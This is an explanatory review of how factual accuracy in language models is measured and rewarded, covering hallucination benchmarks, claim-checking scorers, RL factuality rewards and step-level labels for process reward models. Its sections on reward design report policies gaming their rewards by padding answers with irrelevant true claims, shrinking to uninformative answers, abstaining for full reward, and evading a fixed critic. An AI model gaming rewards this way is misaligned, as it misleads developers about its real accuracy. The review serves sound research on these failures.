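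Longer answers are a simpler explanation, since more claims mean more chances to be wrong. This explanation fits QwQ better than R1, which gave fewer supported claims than V3. Length alone also doesn't explain lower factual precision, because precision is the share of claims that are supported. Longer answers would lower it only if the extra claims were less reliable than those a shorter answer would have included.

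The incentive to guess, which maths training shares with other right-or-wrong grading, best fits the controlled experiments, in which models became less likely to refuse. Yu and colleagues rate the evidence for this explanation as "supported", but they still want a decisive test that starts several training runs from one model and changes only the reward. They rate the evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in long reasoning as "limited or mixed", partly because longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to correct itself.

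### Results from 2026

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025, which newer versions have replaced. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For coding, a whole response failed if it used an invented package or function. The table shows average hallucination rates.

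| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | – |

Reasoning helped the two OpenAI models but not DeepSeek's, and more reasoning didn't always help further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. It also made more claims at high effort than without reasoning, so longer answers aren't necessarily less accurate. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level of effort.

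In a separate test with short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on little-known artworks and papers, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. Teaching a model to reason therefore does not have to make it refuse less often, although it did in the 2025 experiments.

Web search had the largest effect, cutting Opus 4.5's average rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Fan and colleagues also measured the two kinds of failure separately on research questions.

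| Model | Source missing or wrong | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references in both models. It removed a smaller share of the unsupported content, 30% for GPT-5.2 and 65% for Opus 4.5. In percentage points, though, unsupported content fell at least as much as bad references did, because it was much more common without search. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they could find a real paper without being able to check what it said. The automatic judge was also less reliable on content, agreeing with human annotators 87.9% of the time, compared with 97.0% on references.

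Companies' own figures can differ greatly from results on other benchmarks. In its August 2025 system card, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, without web search (cited by Fan and colleagues). On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 64.8%. LongFact covers topics that are well documented on the web, while HalluHard requires detailed, cited claims about more specialised topics.

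Companies have also reported opposite changes from one model to the next. According to Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek reported that R1 improved on SimpleQA, while OpenAI found that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. These scores reflect everything that went into the finished models, so a company would have to report results from just before and just after RLVR to show what that stage contributed. Kirichenko and colleagues could make that comparison for Tülu 3 only because its developers had released the intermediate versions.

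## How can a long answer with many claims be scored?

*FActScore* and its successors SAFE and VeriScore score a long answer, such as a biography, by checking each atomic claim against documents. Developers can't score a biography against a stored answer, because two good biographies of the same person can contain quite different facts. These methods began as model evaluations, and several teams have turned such scores into rewards. The policy can then raise its score by leaving out information or adding irrelevant facts, so developers have put much of their design work into preventing this.

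### From an answer to a score

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a model-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Checking that statement can take five steps:

1. A language model extracts the atomic claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford".
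2. It makes the claim self-contained by replacing "the film" with the title.
3. A search engine or other retriever finds passages that might confirm the claim.
4. A language model reads the claim and the passages and decides whether they support it.
5. A program divides the number of supported claims by the total, which gives the answer's factual precision.

*FActScore* leaves out the second step and compares every claim with a single Wikipedia page, in this case Flaherty's. SAFE rewrites each claim, discards any irrelevant to the question, and runs five Google searches for each remaining claim. VeriScore also uses Google, but it extracts only claims that a search could verify, so opinions and advice don't count.

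### Where errors enter

The score depends on how the extractor divides a sentence. If an answer says Kalai's dissertation was done at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, the university is right and the year is wrong. The sentence scores 0 out of 1 if it is treated as one claim and 1 out of 2 if it is split into two. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) adds a second pass to split lists that the extractor left whole and to resolve leftover pronouns. That pass must keep qualifiers attached, because "the drug works in mice" becomes a different claim without "in mice". *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to run the whole process, scores extraction separately by comparing the extracted claims with an annotated list. This extraction score falls when the model misses a claim or splits one needlessly.

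Extraction can also remove expressions of doubt. The extraction prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* tells the model to turn statements hedged with phrases such as "may be" into plain factual claims. A policy that hedges a wrong claim may therefore score no better than one that asserts it, and leaving the claim out is safer than hedging it.

Retrieval causes other errors. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention who directed the film, so *FActScore* marks a true claim as unsupported, although the film's page confirms it. Google search finds more sources, but its short snippets can mislead without context. Sometimes retrieval fails completely. The KnowRL reward, whose claim checks seemed to contribute little on short questions, looks up Wikipedia pages by title. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproduction study, found that these checks provide no signal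 on open-ended prompts, because those prompts don't come with a page title to look up.

If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, a model can label the claim inconclusive, but it still counts towards the total and lowers precision as much as a false claim would.

### How well the checkers agree with people

Zhao and colleagues built another checker, BAFE, to reduce these errors. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE makes the claim self-contained and runs one Google search. To test it, the researchers had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies, then compared each checker's verdicts with the majority verdict.

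| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE did better than SAFE while running a fifth as many searches per claim. Zhao and colleagues think this is because Wikipedia pages give fuller context than snippets, and because SAFE's extra searches mostly return duplicates and distractions.

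High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a checker would make a good reward. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true. A checker that accepts everything agrees with people on 90 of them, but its J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) is 0. A checker that accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones has the same agreement but a J of 0.8. About 90% of the 786 claims may well have been true, since BAFE estimated the precision of GPT-4o's biographies at 90.5% to 94.5%. An agreement of 89% is therefore hard to interpret without separate error rates for true and false claims.

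SAFE is also too slow and expensive for most training. A typical run in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* had 2,000 steps with 128 answers each, or 256,000 answers. At the prices above, scoring them all with SAFE would cost about $126,000 and take 14 years if done one at a time. BAFE would cost about $17,000 and take three and a half years. Chen and colleagues made VeriScore fast enough for training mainly by checking all of an answer's claims in parallel, which cut the average time from 2 minutes to less than 5 seconds.

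### Precision favours short answers

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Precision probably drops later in an answer because the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones. The drop was larger when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. It is less likely that early mistakes lead to later ones. When the researchers changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, such as the date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there, the precision of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the continuation as a whole was no less accurate than before.

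The less certain facts are still mostly true. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, these figures imply that about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words are correct. A reward based on precision alone would still favour leaving these claims out, because they lower average precision.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues designed a reward to counter this. If an answer makes $T$ claims and VeriScore finds support for $F$ of them, the reward is

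$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is almost the same as precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much precision the policy should give up for detail. For example, we can leave out the third term and compare a short answer with 9 of 10 claims supported to a long one with 40 of 50.

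| | Short answer (9 of 10) | Long answer (40 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 0.818 | 0.784 |
| Total at $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.841 | 0.821 |
| Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.048 | 1.156 |

The short answer scores higher at 0.01 and the long one at 0.1, with the ranking switching at about 0.024. The long answer contains 31 more correct claims but also 9 more unsupported ones. Whether the extra correct claims are worth the extra unsupported ones depends on the reader, and the formula can't determine that.

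The reward also sets a confidence threshold for each additional claim, much like the threshold for answering a short question. With $\lambda = 0$, adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being supported changes the first term from $F/(T+1)$ to an average of $(F+q)/(T+2)$, which is an increase if $q$ is greater than $F/(T+1)$. For the short answer above, a new claim has to be at least 82% likely to pass, or 73% at $\lambda = 0.1$. The threshold is lower for worse answers, so if half of an answer is wrong, adding almost any claim with better than even odds raises the reward.

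A true but irrelevant claim almost always passes and so raises the first two terms. In one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The third term is supposed to stop this. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained with different combinations of terms, averaged over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in general quality.

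| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

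The model with the best factual scores had the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with true but irrelevant general statements. Rewarding relevance lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, but raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. They chose this version as their main model, so their headline result doesn't use the detail term. The number of supported claims rose even without that term, perhaps because of the 1 in the denominator, which gives one correct claim out of one a score of 0.5 and ten out of ten a score of 0.91.

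Relevance was also the main advantage of reinforcement learning over simpler training. DPO on pairs of answers chosen with VeriScore reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as reinforcement learning, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

However, the relevance bonus has a fixed size ($\mu = 0.1$ in the experiments), so enough padding can outweigh it. A policy with 9 supported claims out of 10 can make up for losing the bonus by adding 14 true but irrelevant claims at $\lambda = 0$, or 6 at $\lambda = 0.1$. That fits the drop in win rate in the last row of the table. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports the same weakness in a rerun of the method. The reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims because the factual term dominated the relevance term. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained irrelevant claims.

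SAFE's relevance filter was an earlier attempt at the same problem. Zhao and colleagues left it out of BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in ordinary model answers and earlier research had found that the filter discards relevant facts. Omitting it is reasonable when evaluating models that weren't trained against the checker, but would be risky in a reward, since training can produce irrelevant statements.

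### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler method called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A retriever selects eight passages from web pages stored for the prompt. Qwen3-32B then checks the whole answer against the passages for contradictions. The answer scores 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise. Because this method doesn't extract and check claims one by one, it runs two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

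The study compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B. The long-form hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims in answers about people and other subjects. The short-form rate is the share of wrong answers on two question sets, PopQA and GPQA, when the prompt allows "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to measure general quality.

| Training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
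|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitating the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The LLM judge scored answers from 0 to 10 for overall quality, and training on its scores made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

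Binary RAR leads VeriScore on long answers by only 3.1 points for this model, but by 9.2 points for the smaller Qwen3-4B. The gap in general quality is more striking. Part of it may come from the choice of baseline, because the study describes a reward based on VeriScore alone, without Chen and colleagues' relevance bonus, and Chen's own model became less helpful when that bonus was removed. The Binary RAR researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, so those benchmarks are not a fully independent test of what training preserved.

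In biographies, the Binary RAR model mostly removed false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

The model also learned to abstain. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores 1, the same as a correct answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, the model abstained 55.2% of the time after training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

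By the formula for short answers, a reward of 1 for abstaining puts the confidence threshold at 100%, so the policy could earn full reward by never answering. The KL penalty prevents this because it favours keeping accepted answers in their original proportions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, answers wrongly 70% and abstains 10%. Without the wrong answers, it would be correct two thirds of the time and abstain one third. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proves a similar result, that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of those without.

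Preserving that distribution doesn't stop answers from getting shorter, because short answers are more likely to be free of errors. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 50 claims passes 8% of the time. A model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would end up giving the 10-claim kind about 89% of the time.

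In training with a penalty weight of 0.001, the policy learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. But 0.001 is also the listed setting for the 8B model, whose AlpacaEval score barely changed. The weight needed to avoid the problem may therefore depend on the model or on when training stops.

The study also tried changing one feature of the reward at a time. Each of these versions lowered general quality:

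- VeriScore with a pass mark of 50%, which still depended on the style of the answer.
- The share of claims that the documents don't contradict, which the policy raised by adding true but less relevant statements.
- A score from 0 to 10 from the same verifier, which turned out to prefer certain styles.

A binary reward therefore has to be based on a verdict that covers the whole answer, so that extra true statements can't make up for a false one.

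### Why "no contradiction" does not mean "true"

Binary RAR's verifier is instructed to accept information that is missing from the documents, as long as nothing contradicts it. The table shows how ideal versions of both kinds of check would treat the title of Kalai's dissertation.

| Title in the answer | Retrieved pages | Check for support | Check for contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Give the title | Accept | Accept |
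| Real | Don't mention it | Reject | Accept |
| Invented | Give the real title | Reject | Reject |
| Invented | Don't mention it | Reject | Accept |

Suppose the retrieved pages give the title in 60% of cases. A check that accepts only supported titles then accepts 60% of real titles and no invented ones, while a check that rejects only contradicted titles accepts every real title and 40% of invented ones. J is 0.6 for both, but they affect training differently when the pages don't give the title. The check for support penalises real and invented titles alike, so the policy learns to leave out whatever the web doesn't document. The check for contradiction rewards both, so the policy gets no signal about which is right.

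Binary RAR's training data makes this problem somewhat harder to see. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and the researchers found the web pages by searching for the reply stored with each prompt. The pages are therefore most likely to cover the facts in that reply. The researchers also dropped any prompt with fewer than three pages, which probably excluded many obscure subjects.

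Still, the policy doesn't seem to have simply switched to claims that nobody can check. The final evaluation of long answers used different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and required support for each claim. It would have counted an invented title as a hallucination even if nothing contradicted it, yet the hallucination rate fell by 24.4 points.

### Checking only the most suspicious claim

If an answer's weakest claim is correct, the whole answer is, so a checker that could always find the weakest claim would need to check only that one. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model, the critic, to find it. The critic reads a biography written by the policy and picks a claim that it expects to be wrong, and *FActScore* checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are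 reversed. Both models are trained with DPO, and the critic has to keep finding new kinds of mistakes as the policy improves.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which wrote eight-sentence biographies of 50 people not used in training. Fixing the number of sentences makes it harder to raise precision by writing less.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | *FActScore* | Checks during training |
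|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| DPO, checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| *RLAC* | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The Wikipedia-based version of Tian and colleagues' training checks every claim. *RLAC* scored 2 points higher than this method with 5.7 times fewer checks. That lead is modest with only 50 test subjects, so the reduction in checks is the stronger result. The reduction grows with length, as *RLAC* needed only 4.4 times fewer checks for shorter, four-sentence biographies.

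The critic reduces the number of checks needed by picking claims that are more likely to be wrong. Late in training, about 40% of the facts it picked were wrong. The finished 4B model's biographies average 21.6 correct and 4.8 incorrect claims, so a random pick would be wrong only 18% of the time. The critic was less useful early in training, when many of its picks were trivial or not errors at all, and the 8B policy's score at first fell from 0.653 to 0.641.

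Training the critic had a benefit that the *FActScore* alone doesn't show. With a critic that never changed, the 4B model reached a *FActScore* of 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a trained critic. But it made only 17.8 correct claims, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training. The model had learned to avoid what the fixed critic checked for, partly by stating less. The external check was also essential. When random verdicts replaced it, the score fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

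*RLAC* inherits the weaknesses of its checker, *FActScore*, which both supplied the training verdicts and graded the results. *FActScore* agreed with people only 70% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test. If it wrongly rejects true claims that are missing from a person's Wikipedia page, the critic can earn rewards by pointing out those claims.

### Do the gains survive a rerun?

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with Chen and colleagues' reward and with Binary RAR, as baselines for their own method, calibration-aware generation. Their Qwen3-8B results can be compared directly with those in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* because both studies measured factual precision on the same biography benchmark.

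| Training | Precision in *Train for Truth* | Precision in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 30.7% |
| VeriScore reward | 48.3% | 29.7% |
| Binary RAR | 54.2% | 29.6% |
| Calibration-aware generation | – | 45.6% |

In the rerun, neither reward improved the biographies. Across five benchmarks, the VeriScore reward left Qwen3-8B's precision almost unchanged (60.3% compared with 60.2%), while Binary RAR raised it to 62.7%.

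The untrained model's scores are fairly close in the two studies, so the disagreement probably comes from the training rather than the grading. Luo and colleagues took their prompts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and these prompts may give the model less practice with names and dates than WildChat's do. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. In the rerun, the biographies contained about as many supported claims as before training, which suggests that this training barely changed how the model wrote them.

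The results for Llama-3.1-8B show a different pattern. Both rewards raised its overall score, which combines precision and recall, from about 61.5 to 68. Recall, defined here as the number of supported claims relative to a typical answer, rose from 67.7% to about 81%, while precision stayed at about 63%. The model gave more correct information, but its share of unsupported claims didn't fall. Chen and colleagues had reported a gain of 23.1 points in precision for the same model, though they used different training prompts, a different grader and a slightly different set of benchmarks.

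Calibration-aware generation uses claim checks without reinforcement learning. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and a program labels the step reliable if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. Finally, the model learns by imitation to write its reasoning, label each step and give the shorter answer, which it then does without searching.

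This raised Qwen3-8B's average precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. In a further stage, a larger model trained in the same way guided the smaller one, which brought recall back up to 76.8% and lowered precision slightly, to 69.7%. The labels influence what the model writes, since relabelling unreliable steps as reliable made answers longer and the opposite change made them shorter.

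VeriScore labels the examples once, before training, so the policy cannot find VeriScore's weak points by trial and error, though it can still learn its mistakes from the labels. The labels are also coarse. At the 40% cut-off that Luo and colleagues recommend, a step with two supported claims and three unsupported ones counts as reliable. In a sample of 1,000 rewritten answers, precision was 79.8%, so the examples the model imitates contain many unsupported claims.

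*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also separates reasoning from the final answer, but it does use reinforcement learning. The model lists its claims with a confidence for each, and a filter builds the answer from the claims whose confidence is high enough. Three of its rewards measure the relevance of the filtered answer, the share of claims a checker could verify, and the share that match the model's reasoning. None of the three measures whether the claims are true, so accuracy depends on how reliable the stated confidences are.

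Human checks of the trained models' answers would help settle which of these gains are real. Chen and colleagues did no such checks, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. At that price, checking all 256,000 answers from a training run would cost about $1 million, but checking 200 answers from each of the four models in the last table would cost $3,200. That sample should be large enough to tell a precision of 54% from one of 30%.

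## How are single reasoning steps labelled right or wrong?

Claim checkers test the statements in a finished answer. Process supervision also tests the reasoning that led to it, because a correct answer can follow from wrong steps. In one problem that Uesato and colleagues used, Tyrion changes face masks twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled the 6 and answered 12. A check against an answer key gives this response full reward despite the nonsensical step, because the final answer is right.

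Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step are rare in easy mathematics and common in hard mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions written by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Today's models would probably do better on the same problems, but an answer key would still miss any wrong steps that remain.

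### Where outcome and process supervision tied

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two main ways. One version imitated worked solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the solutions show every step. The other was given five worked examples, then trained on those of its own solutions that ended in the right answer (outcome training). The two versions had similar rates of wrong final answers, 22.3% with imitation and 23.5% with outcome training. But among solutions with a correct final answer, 11.4% had a faulty step with imitation, compared with 19.8% with outcome training. Because the raters disagreed, these estimates too have wide, overlapping ranges (4.8% to 18.0% and 7.9% to 31.7%).

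The researchers also trained one reward model on final-answer labels and another on human step labels, and used each to choose among 96 solutions from the imitating model. This time the results were close. Final-answer errors were 14.8% with the final-answer labels and 14.1% with the step labels, and the rates of faulty reasoning were 4.4% and 3.5%. The reward model trained on final-answer labels had apparently learned to check steps, because its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. That condition holds for GSM8K but not for Omni-MATH.

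Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process supervision on the harder MATH problems. Their labellers marked each step as good, neutral or bad, and the resulting dataset, PRM800K, became the standard source of human step labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Math-Shepherd* that outcome labels do well on GSM8K because its solutions are short, with fewer steps to get wrong.

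### Labels from people

Developers get step labels from people, from repeated attempts to finish a solution, from critic models, or from formal systems that can check a step mechanically.

Uesato and colleagues showed their raters the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. Every step before the first major mistake was labelled correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones were labelled incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

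Stopping at the first mistake means annotators don't have to decide how to label valid reasoning that follows from an error. If a step concludes that x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra after it may be valid but use the wrong value. Zheng and colleagues use the same rule, so neither dataset records whether a later step would have been right on its own.

Even experts find it hard to label reasoning steps. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and gave them the reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of the five agreed, so their benchmark leaves out many of the steps that are hardest to judge. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared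 with 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions.

### Labels from finishing the solution many times

*Math-Shepherd* replaces the human judgement with an experiment. It cuts a solution off after some step, has a model called the completer finish it $N$ times, and compares the endings with the answer key. The step's label is either soft or hard:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of correct endings}}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one ending is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

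*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) gives an example that can be used to test this procedure. A model has to calculate 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for x = 51,290 and y = 90,718. The correct value of 3x is 153,870, but the model's answer is off by 100, and the error carries through to the total. The procedure cuts the solution after each step and generates 10 completions from each point. Suppose that two of the completions generated after the first step redo the multiplication and reach the right total, but none of those generated after the second step do.

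| Step | Is it true? | Correct endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 153,770 | No | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2y = 181,436 | Yes | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x + 2y = 335,206 | No | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

The hard label is "right" for the model's only mistaken step. It is "wrong" for the correct value of 2y, though a human rater following the first-mistake rule would also mark that value wrong.

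More completions make hard labels more lenient. If a completer recovers from a given error 20% of the time, the probability that at least one completion succeeds is 59% with 4 completions, 83% with 8, and 97% with 16. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with $N = 4$ completions and became less accurate as $N$ grew. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as $N$ grew, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

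Sampling more completions doesn't make the labels measure truth, because they still measure how likely a step is to lead to the right final answer. Almost every continuation of the face-mask solution would reach 12, so its nonsensical step would get a soft label near 1. On factual questions, the label also depends on what the completer knows. Suppose the question is when Kalai finished the dissertation, and the policy first writes that Kalai studied at Harvard. A completer that knows the year will still answer 2001, so the false step gets a label of 1. If the completer doesn't know the year, the true statement that Kalai studied at Carnegie Mellon gets 0.

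These labels work well for choosing or improving final answers. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a reward after each step, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome-trained reward model, it reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. Their step-level reward model also picked correct MATH solutions more often than one trained on PRM800K, perhaps because it had four times as much training data, drawn from models more like the ones being tested.

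The order reverses when the task is to find wrong steps. On *ProcessBench*, where a perfect score is 100, a *Math-Shepherd* reward model scores 31.5 and one trained on PRM800K scores 56.5. The two have different base models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the result supports the advice in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) to measure how well a model detects wrong steps separately from how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

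### Labels from critics that vote

A critic is a language model that reads a solution and gives a verdict on each step. In *SPARK*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, without an answer key. The majority verdict on each step became its label. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM to imitate a check that agreed with the majority on every step.

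This PRM scored 67.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one whose critic had seen the correct final answers. The lead over the last is small, but matching it without those answers is useful. Voting removes mistakes that vary from one check to the next, but not those the critic makes in all 16 checks.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a stricter rule for whole proofs, which pass only if all 8 readings accept them. If each reading independently missed a subtle flaw half the time, a proof with that flaw would pass only 0.4% of the time. But a correct proof that each reading independently accepted 95% of the time would pass only 66% of the time. Real readings are not independent, so the rule will probably catch fewer flaws and reject fewer correct proofs than these figures suggest.

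### Errors known by construction

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has verified. They corrupt one step and have the prover recompute the later steps so that they follow from the error. For most error types, the prover also confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Translating the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language then produces a matched pair. The location of the first error is therefore known, but the errors are only as varied as the templates that produce them. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on 20,000 examples improved from 4.1 to only 19.2 on *ProcessBench*.

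*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels errors that a model made on its own. Claude wrote each proof step in English and in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, without seeing the checker's output. Steps before the first Lean failure count as correct, and the rest as incorrect. Because Lean also rejects sound mathematics written with faulty syntax, a second model call sorts the failures and keeps only the mathematical ones. This produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs.

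The positive labels seem much more reliable than the negative ones. In an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct but found nothing wrong with 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the error types that mostly came from the formal code. In the two largest types they kept, Opus 5 still judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound. The checker is exact, but it checks the Lean code, where a step can fail even if its English version is correct.

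### From labels to one score

Whatever the source of the labels, developers usually train the PRM by minimising cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \ln r_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of steps, $y_i$ is the label of step $i$, and $r_i$ is the PRM's score for it, between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss if the label is 1 and 2.303 if the label is 0. If 70% of a group of steps that the PRM cannot distinguish are labelled 1, the loss is lowest when it scores each of them 0.7. The PRM therefore learns to predict the labeller's judgements, including systematic mistakes. If it is trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels, a score of 0.7 is a prediction about whether continuations from the step reach the correct final answer, not a 70% chance that the step is true.

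Choosing between whole solutions takes one more decision, which is how to combine the step scores. Wang and colleagues use the minimum, whereas Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores. Another option is to take only the last one. These rules can disagree:

| | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.486 | 0.9 |
| Solution B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.450 | 0.8 |

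The minimum prefers B, which has no especially weak step. The product and the last step prefer A.

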